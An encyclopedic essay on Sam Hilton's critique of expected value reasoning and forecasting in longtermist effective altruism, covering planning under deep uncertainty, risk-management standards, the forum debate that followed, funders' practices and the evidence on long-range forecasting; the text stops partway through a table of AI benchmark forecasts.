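# Sam Hilton's critique of expected value and forecasting in longtermist effective altruism

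## Risk, uncertainty and the methods Hilton borrowed from other sectors

*How to think about an uncertain future*, which Sam Hilton posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as weeatquince (2020) on 5 September 2020, criticised the way longtermists make decisions. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and calculation, how to do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. Hilton did not dispute that view, but argued that longtermists had taken a tool that works well for comparing health charities and applied it to questions where nobody knows the numbers. Hilton thought they would do better to learn from people who plan under uncertainty professionally.

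Hilton had been one of those people. According to a profile by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, Hilton spent five years as a civil service policy adviser, during which Hilton led the team responsible for the UK's civil nuclear safety policy and worked on financial stability at the Treasury. Hilton also coordinated the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, and had founded and run Effective Altruism London, so the criticism came from inside the movement. It came well before the Forum's 2022 Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) said the contest would accept pieces posted from the week of 21 March 2022. The final rules, published that June in *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022), set the start at 25 March.

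In an expected value calculation, the decision maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. A grant with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives saved, so it is chosen over a grant that will certainly save 80. Hilton objects to using this calculation to make decisions when the inputs are guesses, but takes no position on whether maximising true expected value is the right ideal.

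That objection rests on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in the 1920s. For Knight, risk is the part of the unknown that one can calculate, and uncertainty is the rest. An insurer with decades of records on house fires faces risk, while a government wondering whether a new disease will appear in the next ten years, and what it would do to people, faces uncertainty. Planners use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Deep uncertainty leaves very little of the formula usable, because without a model there is no list of outcomes to add up, and the missing probabilities and values are the formula's p's and v's.

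### Planning without a forecast

The term belongs to a field called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), which grew up around the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to the military. As Hilton tells it, RAND and the US military began in the late 1980s by asking what growing computing power could do for hard decisions. When it became clear that computers would not predict the future, analysts put their models to a different use and looked for plans that hold up across many possible futures. (Hilton admits to being no historian and to having taken some vague dates from Wikipedia. A footnote moves RAND's scenario planning back to the 1950s or so.)

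Britain's pandemic planning before COVID-19, a case from Hilton's later work, helps to distinguish the field's methods. In February 2021 Hilton told a House of Lords committee, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, that the government had planned for influenza. Its public risk register put the toll from other emerging infectious diseases at up to 100 deaths. The Department of Health's influenza strategy covered isolating the ill and possibly closing schools, but did not discuss lockdowns.

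Assumption-based planning starts from an existing plan. The planner identifies the assumptions it depends on most, asks how badly the plan would fail if each were false, and then looks for a version that would still work. In the British plan, the obvious candidate is the assumption that the next pandemic will be influenza. A planner can see that the stockpiles and the vaccine programme depend on it without estimating the chance of a coronavirus.

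Exploratory modelling involves running a computer model many times. For an epidemic, the modeller varies widely the fatality rate, the speed of spread and the share of people who infect others before feeling ill, and maps the combinations that make the plan fail. A forecaster would instead feed the model the best available data and report the most likely epidemic. Hilton reports that DMDU practitioners think exploratory modelling saves labour. They build a single model that searches for the option with the least regret, meaning the smallest shortfall from the best option in each future, instead of separate models to predict the outcomes of options X, Y and Z.

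In scenario planning, planners first identify the critical uncertainties and write an internally consistent description of the future for each combination of outcomes. They then look for a plan that works in all of these futures. For example, two uncertainties about a new disease might be whether people without symptoms spread it and whether a vaccine arrives within a year. Together they give four futures, and a plan that relies on isolating the sick would work poorly in the two where people without symptoms spread the disease.

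An adaptive plan allows for uncertainty by setting out in advance what to monitor, which readings should trigger a change of course, and which early steps keep later options open. In *A practical guide to long-term planning*, Hilton, again posting as weeatquince (2021), gives the example of Thames Estuary 2100, the Environment Agency's plan for managing tidal flood risk up to the end of the century. The agency designed it to cope with different rates of sea-level rise, so nobody has to know today which rate will occur. Hilton concedes that adaptive plans are not very common, and that assumption-based planning is also uncommon in the parts of UK policy that Hilton knows.

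Michael Wiebe, commenting under the 2020 essay, asked how the first three of these methods differ, since at first sight "they just boil down to 'use critical thinking'". The essay's one-line descriptions make that a fair suspicion, especially about assumption-based planning, which a careful committee could do without a computer. It fits exploratory modelling poorly, because thousands of model runs can reveal a combination of ordinary-looking conditions that would make a plan fail and that clever people in a meeting might never think of. Scenario planning is somewhere in between, since its value depends on whether the planners chose the right uncertainties. Critical thinking might produce only a list of worries, whereas an adaptive plan commits planners to specific steps, such as watching a gauge, setting a threshold or deliberately delaying a decision.

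None of these methods requires estimating the probability of a future event, and many in the field use them for that reason. Hilton quotes a DMDU textbook's claim that deciding under deep uncertainty "requires a paradigm that is not based on predictions of the future". Practitioners often aim for robust satisficing, choosing a plan that does well enough in as many scenarios as possible rather than the one with the highest expected value.

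### Vulnerability assessment

Hilton also borrows from risk management in industry. The traditional method is to list the risks, estimate the impact and likelihood of each, and deal first with those that score high on both. This is harder when the likelihood is a guess. Hilton cites HMSO's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) as an early response to this problem, and reads it as advice to put less weight on likelihood for rare and severe accidents and to avoid ranking risks by cost-benefit analysis alone. But the document does not give up on estimating likelihoods. It sets a target, which Hilton notes in evidence to the Lords, for nuclear stations to keep the risk of killing any one member of the public below one in 100,000 years, and it has an appendix on applying cost-benefit analysis to nuclear safety.

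Hilton says that after the 2008 financial crisis, governments made senior bankers answerable for the mistakes of those beneath them, which drove banks to improve their methods. This led to vulnerability assessment, which compares risks by the damage they would do and how exposed the organisation is, on the assumption that each could happen. Two sets of worst-case scenarios go with it. The first shows the damage each risk would do if the organisation had made no preparations, so that managers can compare the risks. The second shows the damage that would remain after mitigation, so that executives have to face the loss they are still willing to accept.

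An invented example shows what changes. A firm faces two risks, and its analysts can pin down the likelihood of only one of them.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before mitigation | £1,000m | £20m |
| Yearly likelihood | 0.01% to 1% | 10% |
| Expected yearly loss | £0.1m to £10m | £2m |
| Loss left after mitigation | £900m | £5m |

By expected loss, A ranks above B only if A's likelihood is more than 0.2% a year, and the estimates for A range from 0.01% to 1%. Taking a middle value does not settle the ranking, because there are two natural ways to choose one. The ordinary average is about 0.5%, which gives A an expected loss of about £5m and puts it first. The midpoint in orders of magnitude is 0.1%, which gives £1m and puts B first. Hilton's remark that such estimates "can be orders of magnitude out" applies here, and the analysts could argue about the ranking for months.

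A vulnerability assessment assumes that both risks happen and compares the losses that remain after the firm's preparations, which are £900m for A and £5m for B. The preparations remove only a tenth of the loss from A but three quarters of the loss from B, so the firm is less prepared for A. The firm can make this comparison without estimating how likely each risk is or choosing a period over which to measure that likelihood.

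The assessment is good at finding gaps in the firm's protection but much less useful for deciding how much to spend on closing them. A third risk with the same £1,000m loss and a likelihood of one in a billion would rank level with A unless somebody removed it from the list as too far-fetched, which is itself a judgement of likelihood. Spending decisions also require such judgements. Suppose that £3m a year would cut the loss left by A from £900m to £100m. In expected value terms, the programme pays for itself only if A's yearly likelihood is above 0.375%, which lies inside the range that the analysts could not narrow. A cautious board might pay anyway, but it would hardly do so for the one-in-a-billion risk, so it would still be relying on some rough sense of likelihood.

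A stronger argument for keeping two sets of worst cases also comes from pandemic planning. The UK government describes each risk by a single "reasonable worst-case scenario". In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a House of Commons committee how planners had chosen the one for influenza. The true worst case was a transmissible bird flu that killed 60% of those who caught it, but planners thought this "almost unpreparable for" and used the Spanish flu instead, because the National Health Service could reasonably plan for it. Hilton cites the exchange because the resulting figure mixes how bad the disease could be with how much the state was prepared to do about it. Anyone who used that figure to compare influenza with other risks was partly comparing how much the state was prepared to do about each. With two sets, the 60% case would have stayed in the first, and the second would have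 shown the decision not to prepare for it.

### Likelihood in current risk standards

In the 2020 essay, Hilton claimed that current best practice in industry "mostly does away with likelihood assessments" and that government agencies had recently begun to follow. The support for this is thin. In the Lords evidence, Hilton cites one guidance note for the two-scenario practice, issued in 2013 by the company Risk Management Capability Ltd, and gives no source for a general move to vulnerability assessment. Hilton also makes a milder claim there, that the private sector "is moving" towards this approach, and warns against relying too heavily on uncertain likelihoods in areas where assessors still use them.

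The stronger claim does not fit ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline on the subject, which was already two years old when the essay appeared. The guideline, usually known as ISO 31000, comes from the International Organization for Standardization and applies to organisations of any kind. A note under its definition of risk lists the usual ingredients as sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood. In the part on risk analysis, ISO (2018) lists the likelihood of events and consequences first among the factors to consider.

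ISO defines likelihood loosely, as any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged, and expressed in numbers or words. A firm can therefore follow the guideline using terms like "rare" and "likely" without giving a percentage. ISO also warns that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and says that a combination of techniques generally gives more insight. It lists vulnerabilities among the things to look for when identifying risks, and says decision makers should know how much risk remains after treatment, which is close to Hilton's second set of scenarios. The third edition of ISO's *Risk management*, meant to replace the 2018 text, had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026.

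British government practice is even further from the claim. The UK government's latest register, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, assesses the likelihood and potential impact of the risks facing the country. According to the companion guide, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials place each risk on a grid of five impact levels by five likelihood bands, which run from under 0.2% to over 25%. The bands cover the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two for malicious acts, where threats change faster. Officials rate a future pandemic as catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%. The UK government's *Health security risk assessment* (2025) also scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5.

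Wide bands reduce the problem of false precision but don't remove it. If the invented Risk A is placed on the register's scale as an accident, its yearly likelihood of between 0.01% and 1% becomes roughly 0.05% to 4.9% over five years, which could put it in any of the three lowest bands. Risk B, at about 41%, belongs in the top band. Hilton's worry about the risks with the least reliable numbers therefore still applies to the official method. Officials seem to share this worry up to a point. Because nobody can perfectly predict how risks will unfold, the UK government supplements the likelihood scores by preparing for consequences that many risks have in common, such as the loss of essential services, whatever the cause.

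One could reply for Hilton that the register shows common practice, not best practice. Hilton has criticised it at length, partly for leaving out risks because of very speculative likelihood estimates, and CSER's *Risk management in the UK*, which Hilton wrote with Caroline Baylon in 2020, recommends greater use of vulnerability-based assessment. But Hilton's own proposals still use likelihoods. The Lords evidence suggests that the government adopt quantitative probability estimates, each with a score for the quality of the evidence behind it, and praises the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's fiscal watchdog, for publishing forecasts that others can check. By October 2021 Hilton was describing UK risk management as a sequence in which officials scan for new risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, and then write reasonable worst cases to guide policy. Hilton added that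 the register did none of these steps particularly well in practice, but was criticising the execution and still held that "all these tools should work together".

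## The eight mistakes, and whether longtermists make them

Hilton's criticism of longtermists is compatible with risk professionals still scoring likelihoods, as they do. It depends only on professional planners having added other tools for cases where the numbers are poor, and on longtermists mostly not having done so. In the 2020 essay, written under the name weeatquince, Hilton attributes the difference to the movement's history. In the mid-2000s some Oxford academics wanted to know which programmes for the world's poorest people worked, and compared them by expected value. Giving What We Can spread the idea from 2009. Effective altruists then took up animal welfare, AI and the long-run future, and as far as Hilton could tell they used expected value in each new area "without much questioning if these were the best tools".

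Hilton points out that specialists who face high uncertainty have moved beyond simple cost-benefit analysis, and treats their practice as a sensible default. Replying to a comment in August 2021, Hilton argued by analogy that because most large businesses have a board and a chief executive, a founder should have a good reason before doing without them. Hilton also holds that each extra decision tool improves a decision. Someone choosing a project can consult intuition, friends and experts, calculate an expected value, build the best case against each option and go through a checklist. Hilton considers a tool made for the job better still, such as the methods traders design for their own kind of trading.

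The argument from feedback is the hardest to answer. A charity that distributes bed nets can count malaria cases afterwards, but longtermists can't check their results this way because the people they hope to help do not exist yet. Hilton asks how longtermists would know if their tools "had a tendency to lead us astray". If things would look the same whether or not the tools worked, the absence of visible failure is no evidence that expected value calculations work. Scenario planning has the same problem when the goal is centuries away, so the argument supports using a mix of tools more than it supports replacing expected value with any single alternative.

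Hilton's criticisms concern expected value calculation as a tool, so a longtermist does not make any of the eight mistakes just by aiming to maximise true expected value. Someone with that aim may still pursue it badly by multiplying guesses. Hilton's approach to chess, mentioned in a discussion of long-term goals, shows how an aim can be separate from a method of calculation. Hilton tries to win by moving pieces to where they have more reach, without plotting the whole game.

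### What the eight mistakes are

Hilton's first, general charge is that longtermists rely too heavily on the expected value calculation as their main tool for decisions. Hilton also accuses them of seeking spurious accuracy when they estimate how many people will ever live or how many stars humans might colonise. Hilton thinks nobody needs such figures because the future is plainly big long before the sun dies. Hilton also thinks longtermists overrate forecasting, which means assigning probabilities to stated future events and scoring them against what happens. Hilton considers forecasting good for the short to medium term but "probably not even the best tool for long-term planning".

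Hilton makes two more charges about the plans this reasoning produces. A calculation can look more precise than it is, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. Hilton therefore expects longtermists to undervalue unknown risks and broad efforts to shape the future, and to concentrate too much on specific risks. Michael St Jules, a frequent commenter under the essay, asked which decision procedure would favour broad efforts, since their effects are often more speculative, and could suggest only weighing many weak arguments without combining them into one number. Hilton also thinks longtermists plan too little for a changing world. Hilton says some effective altruists seemed surprised that the arguments in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* fitted poorly with machine learning five years later. People who prepare and adapt would watch for signs that their plans should change, and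 might build general skill in risk management policy instead of specialising in AI policy.

Another mistake is overconfidence in cause prioritisation, which means deciding which problems deserve money and effort before deciding how to tackle them. This follows from the other mistakes, because rankings made with doubtful tools are also doubtful. Hilton also tells longtermists to stop worrying about two puzzles that seem to come from using the wrong tool. One is cluelessness, the problem that the long-run effects of an act may be so uncertain that we cannot tell whether it does more good than harm. The other is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm dominates the calculation. The last mistake is failing to learn from other communities, including businesses, which plan one quarter, one year and three years ahead.

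Of the eight charges, those about spurious accuracy, unknown risks, cause prioritisation and the two puzzles are much weaker if longtermists do not decide by calculating expected values. But they could still forecast too much, fail to adapt their plans or ignore outsiders.

### The "straw longtermist" reply

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied on the day the essay appeared that Hilton had pointed out problems "a straw longtermist might have", and that it was hard to tell whether actual longtermists had them. The comment received 69 points on the forum, and the essay received 63. Shah agreed that explicit calculations are not a great way to reason, but questioned whether longtermists relied on them, since Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had argued against doing so. Shah's evidence was a set of posts that Holden Karnofsky had written for the charity evaluator GiveWell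 before Open Philanthropy existed, in which he warned against trusting a formula whose inputs are mostly guesses.

Shah also distinguished between using a model to aid a decision and committing in advance to follow its output, and objected only to the latter. Hilton replied that most DMDU work is quantitative modelling, and that the complaint was about overusing one type of model. By this point the two disagreed mainly about how longtermists make decisions in practice.

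St Jules looked for examples and found some on both sides. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, chose problems with a framework that St Jules described as expected value estimation on a logarithmic scale. Adding scores on such a scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. Yet 80,000 Hours also cautioned against explicitly trying to calculate and maximise expected value. Two published models of the value of longtermist work supported Hilton's case better, because the modellers had set minimum values for important success probabilities without justifying them well. If the chance of success can never fall below some minimum, a large enough future guarantees a large result. On the other side, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz had weighed many separate arguments in their defence of reducing extinction risk. St Jules concluded that settling the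 matter would require a more systematic review.

Shah and St Jules then argued over *The case for strong longtermism*, a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Shah read its calculations as illustrations of a simple argument that, because the expected size of the future is vast and all consequences matter equally, influencing the far future plausibly does more good than influencing the near future. St Jules replied that Greaves and MacAskill also defend particular interventions, and that those defences are speculative. Shah answered that investors and research funders use the same kinds of argument to decide where to try for a big success, and asked what they should do instead. St Jules then addressed the paper's last defence, that further research might find a good intervention. St Jules called this Pascalian because it needs the chance of success to be large enough,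 and asked "How large and why?" St Jules accepted explicit calculations as long as nobody relied on a single one, but preferred to vary the inputs and see whether the answer changed, which is close to the exploratory modelling Hilton recommends.

Stephen Clare, who worked at the donor advisory group Founders Pledge, doubted that longtermist grants relied much on expected value calculations. Clare thought most grantmakers considered how strongly a project was causally connected to the long-term future, for instance through reducing extinction risk. Hilton then admitted to having taken the opposite view "somewhat based on vague experience without doing a full assessment". It therefore remains unproven that grantmakers made the first mistake. St Jules's examples show that the mistake does occur, but they come mostly from published arguments about which causes matter.

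### Roodman's growth report as a test case

The most detailed disagreement was over research that Open Philanthropy had published that June, which Hilton had linked to as an example of spurious accuracy. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted models to estimates of the world's economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, growth tended to speed up as the economy got larger. Projected forward, this pattern can lead to infinite output in a finite time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. Roodman added random shocks to the model, hoping to make such an explosion possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model it was still all but certain, with a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years.

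Roodman did not believe the model's prediction of infinite output. The model underpredicted output in 1820, which fell at the 95th percentile of its forecast from earlier history, and overpredicted growth since 1990. When Roodman included the depletion of natural resources in a related model, the explosion turned into a collapse. Roodman concluded that the human economy may be unstable, and that if the old pattern continues, AI is the most plausible route to another burst of growth.

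Clare said that this was a test of whether explosive growth is plausible, and no attempt to estimate the value of the future. A projection that reaches infinity in 2047 would be useless for that purpose anyway. Shah went further and argued that the research could have redirected money. The argument has four steps:

1. Before the work was complete, it was plausible that Roodman would conclude that we should not expect rapid growth soon.
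2. That conclusion would make AI risk much less important, because without rapid growth there would be no transformative AI.
3. Open Philanthropy would then presumably put less money into AI and more into other areas.
4. The research was therefore valuable in advance, since it had a real chance of changing major decisions.

Hilton had already objected that extreme growth might come from biotechnology and human enhancement instead of AI. But Shah's second step requires only that an absence of such growth would count against transformative AI. Hilton also claimed to have expected the report to change little, arguing that attempts to predict the long-run future are generally less useful than other research. Shah asked which of the four steps was wrong, and Hilton did not say.

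Hilton could have challenged the first step. As Roodman acknowledges, Michael Kremer and Robin Hanson had studied the long acceleration years earlier, so a finding that pointed firmly the other way was unlikely. The third step is also open to doubt, because a model that fails to predict the industrial revolution is a poor reason to move money in either direction. Even so, Shah's conclusion does not require the research to have had a large chance of redirecting money. If it had a 2% chance of moving $100m to uses that were 10% better, it would have been worth $200,000. The inputs to this expected value calculation are invented, which is why both sides could so easily defend or dismiss the same report.

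The report is in any case a poor example of spurious accuracy, because Roodman was not counting future people or stars. Hilton's other two examples were a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney and a journal article that Hilton had not read. Shah had read neither and so did not test the charge against them.

### What changed in 2021

In October 2021 Hilton, again writing as weeatquince, restated the case at greater length and more gently, without the list of mistakes. Hilton described a gap between longtermist researchers and the people who make long-term plans for governments, and offered the planners' methods to the researchers.

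Hilton reports that long-term plans almost always become more detailed as the dates get closer. Planners start with a vision, often undated, and set high-level targets perhaps 10 to 30 years ahead. They then set more detailed targets for the next few years and work out the steps to reach them. In Britain's climate policy, for example, the law sets a target of net zero emissions by 2050, an advisory committee recommends carbon budgets for 5 to 15 years ahead, and the government works out policies to meet them.

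Targets rarely go beyond about 30 years, a limit Hilton takes from Roman Krznaric's book *The Good Ancestor*. Hilton doubts that short-sighted politics explains this limit, because forestry and climate planners have good reasons to care about the distant future and still concentrate on the next few decades. Hilton concludes that in most contexts the best anyone can do is to be in a good position in 30 years, so a billion-year plan would be practically indistinguishable from a thousand-year one.

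Jack Malde, who had commented on a draft, objected that people can influence events further off, for example by investing money for later use. Hilton agreed, and explained that the limit applies to targets, as when governments set goals for 2050 to prevent a climate disaster in 2100. Malde also asked what a 30-year vision for misaligned AI would look like, and what was wrong with simply doing alignment research and getting people into positions where they could act on it. Hilton conceded that the planning tools are less useful where solutions are technical and fairly obvious, but thought they would help more with a problem like shaping the incentives of whoever eventually develops a transformative AI.

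Hilton's view of forecasting changed the most. Hilton now treats forecasting as one of three families of tools, alongside exploring a wide range of futures and visualising them for decision makers, and calls it powerful because forecasters can check their predictions against events. Hilton also asks for more of it, saying that estimates of existential risk over 25 years or less would be really useful for policy. Hilton lists eight possible reasons for the gap between researchers and planners, including "I am wrong", meaning that perhaps longtermists do not overuse forecasting and practitioners underuse it. Hilton also brings back expected value calculations, as part of the standard way policymakers compare options. For high-stakes or very uncertain decisions, Hilton wants planners to also test whether a plan holds up across different assumptions and scenarios.

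The tone had changed more than the opinion. Hilton still thought that research on the world 1,000 or more years ahead would rarely help anyone set a strategy, and admitted in a footnote that making the post feel fair "was an effort".

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, replied that longtermists use their concern for the far future mainly to choose causes, such as reducing existential risk, whereas Hilton's tools help people in any area plan for its long-term goals. He thought longtermists get much of their advantage from their choice of cause. Longtermists who chose nuclear disarmament, for example, might work on the short-term goal of restoring a lapsed treaty, but they would need a long-term plan to eliminate nuclear weapons over the rest of the century.

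Hilton mostly agreed, but wanted to use the planning tools to choose causes as well. Hilton regularly had to decide whether to approach politicians about AI, biological risks or better institutions, and found that scenarios, vulnerability assessments and short-term risk estimates would help most. Ord's division does not remove the original worry, because it applies longtermist reasoning where the numbers are least reliable. But when Malde asked whether the established tools would identify different risks, Hilton doubted that the answers would differ drastically, and expected at most a greater focus on unforeseen dangers. The charge of overconfident cause prioritisation therefore matters much less in practice.

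### How funders describe their decisions now

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and has since described how it makes both kinds of choice. *Strategic Cause Selection* says that staff choose causes by looking at importance, neglectedness and tractability as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness. In 2020 St Jules had hesitated to call these criteria a form of expected value estimation, but the funder's own description comes close to that. Staff now put significantly more weight on importance than they did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability, because they found tractability difficult to assess. Hilton might welcome their caution about predicting progress, but the change also gives more influence to scale, the factor on which longtermist causes do best.

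Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* gives the example of a grant for a portable scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the probability of each step needed for success, from regulators validating the scanner to manufacturers using less lead. They expected about 23,000 years of healthy life for $350,000, well above their minimum of roughly one such year per $50. They say these methods are most developed in global health, and "similar principles" guide the rest of their work. They also call the numbers tools to aid decisions, "not the full basis for making any particular grant", which is the distinction Shah drew in 2020.

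Accounts from the funder's catastrophic risk teams fit Clare's description better than Hilton's. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Abbey Chaver describes mapping the security research that AI seems to need and estimating how many people work on each part, to find gaps. Trevor Levin looks for the piece of evidence most likely to change the decision, which may mean a fifteen-minute call to an expert. Chris Bakerlee describes checking a fellowship's assumptions, track record and possible downsides before recommending it. None of the three mentions an expected value calculation, though a recruitment article might not include one anyway. Another hiring post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes a programme that expects to give about $1 billion in AI grants that year. In the comments, a member of the AI staff refers to an "ROI bar", a minimum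 return on investment, so someone there compares grants by the good they do per dollar. But the same person expects new staff to spend much of their time on strategy, finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for longtermist philanthropists, wants more of the practice that Hilton criticised. *My cost effectiveness unit* (2026) sets out a single scale for comparing donations, on which one unit is a 1% improvement in the expected value of the future for every $5 billion spent. If electing a particular congressional candidate would improve the future by 0.25%, and an extra $1m would raise the candidate's chance of winning by 6 percentage points, that donation would score 75. Stein-Perlman says some of the inputs in such examples are placeholders, and complains that nearby grantmakers only partly work this way or are only somewhat competent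 at it. By his account, Open Philanthropy was already using the method around 2020, when it cautiously estimated that saving one world from biological catastrophe would cost $200 trillion.

Stein-Perlman also thinks that most people are bad at choosing the numbers, so their errors will affect their conclusions more than real differences between grants will. A commenter recalls that the forecaster Nuño Sempere asked six people to value pieces of research by comparing them in pairs, and found that their preferences were inconsistent and that they disagreed widely. Sempere was at first suspicious of Hilton's essay but came round to it within two months, remarking that an expected value calculation for one charity was "just really noisy".

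A formula in Stein-Perlman's post shows how much the noise matters. Suppose a score is the product of four independent inputs, and each estimate has a 50% chance of being within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. A grant that looks 2.1 times as good as another then has a 75% chance of being better. If the factor is ten, which is the scale of error Hilton had in mind, the grant must look about 670 times as good to have the same chance.

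## How well forecasting and its alternatives have worked

In the 2020 essay, posted under the name weeatquince, Hilton argued that forecasting suits the short and medium term better than long-term planning. Hilton also quoted the DMDU textbook's harsher judgment that every existing method of forecasting has "fundamental weaknesses". Two days later, Stephen Clare objected to the essay's omission of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions. Clare said that Tetlock's forecasters competed against US military and intelligence analysts through the 1990s and 2000s and beat them soundly. Clare granted that forecasting had not taken over strategic decisions in those organisations, but took Tetlock's continued funding from intelligence projects as a sign that they saw some value in it.

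### What Tetlock tested

Clare's account treats two projects as one. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the first began in the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock asked specialists to forecast political and economic events one, three and five years ahead, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He compared their forecasts with those of people from other fields and with simple statistical rules. The specialists struggled to beat the outsiders, and for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also struggled to beat the assumption that the past rate of change would continue.

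According to the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock later found "superforecasters", people who were spectacularly good at forecasting, while building winning teams for a tournament set up by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. A contributor to the forum thread *Why is EA so enthusiastic about forecasting*, summarising Tetlock's book on superforecasters, writes that they consistently outperformed even top intelligence experts. But the contributor adds that all the questions were short-term, and that the organisers chose events they thought had a probability between 5% and 95%. Tetlock, the contributor says, expects forecasts beyond a few years to be fairly useless. People also dispute how fair such contests between forecasters and experts have been.

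Clare's example therefore does little to weaken the critique by Hilton, who had already endorsed forecasting over that range. The same is true of a much larger study from October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers examined about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, although the crowds were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

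### Forecasts over decades

Evidence about longer-range forecasts is scarce, partly because old predictions are hard to score. According to Open Philanthropy, many are too vague to be judged true or false, and the statistics needed to check the precise ones may no longer exist.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* by using forecasts that Tetlock had collected as a sideline in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. They judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether various national borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers.

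They used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, people who had studied the subject professionally had an average score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others (lower is better). The specialists also beat a rule that assigned every country the rate at which countries actually went nuclear, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. When the specialists put a country's chances of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, expertise made no difference, and both groups scored about 0.15 over 25 years. Someone who knew in advance that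 9 of the 40 cases would end in a change, and so gave each a 22.5% chance, would have scored 0.17.

Forecasts made 25 years ahead can contain real information. But Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance, and attributed the forecasters' success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The samples were small, and respondents spent about a minute on each country. The scale had no option between zero and 10%, and 65% of answers were zero.

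Longtermists are mostly interested in disasters that have no track record, and the study is more discouraging about these. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists said 11% within 25 years and the others said 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had occurred before 2007, because they had thought it less likely. Their advantage on this question therefore depends on a single outcome. For the next hundred years the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had forecast proliferation better doesn't help in choosing between them.

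Forecasters can also miscalculate how probabilities accumulate over long horizons. If the chance of an event in each period is *f*, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 20% chance every five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their forecasts for later dates by less than the formula implies. The nuclear specialists' forecasts were closest to the formula.

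However, this kind of study cannot settle Hilton's claim, which compared forecasting with other planning tools. Tetlock and colleagues compared forecasters with one another and with simple rules. Testing whether forecasting is the best tool for a 25-year plan would require comparing forecasters' plans with scenario planners' plans.

### Short-run accuracy and existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, wanted a way to judge forecasts of human extinction without waiting until 2100. If the people who do best on near-term questions also agree about long-term risks, that would be a reason to trust their view. In 2022 the institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament with 172 questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more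 pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much.

The first 38 questions have resolved, and so far the shortcut has not worked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk are all close to zero. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat the mechanical rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

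This was a weak test because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions make a mechanical rule look better than it is and make it hard to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

Until then, there is no way to tell who is right in very large disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of worried specialists put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters put it at 0.12%. An expected value calculation using the first figure makes preventing such a catastrophe about 170 times as valuable as one using the second. This gap illustrates Hilton's complaint about multiplying guesses, even though these guesses come from people who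 forecast with care.

### The forecasts of AI

The tournament's worst forecasts were about AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results of three language model tests and to AI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
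| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
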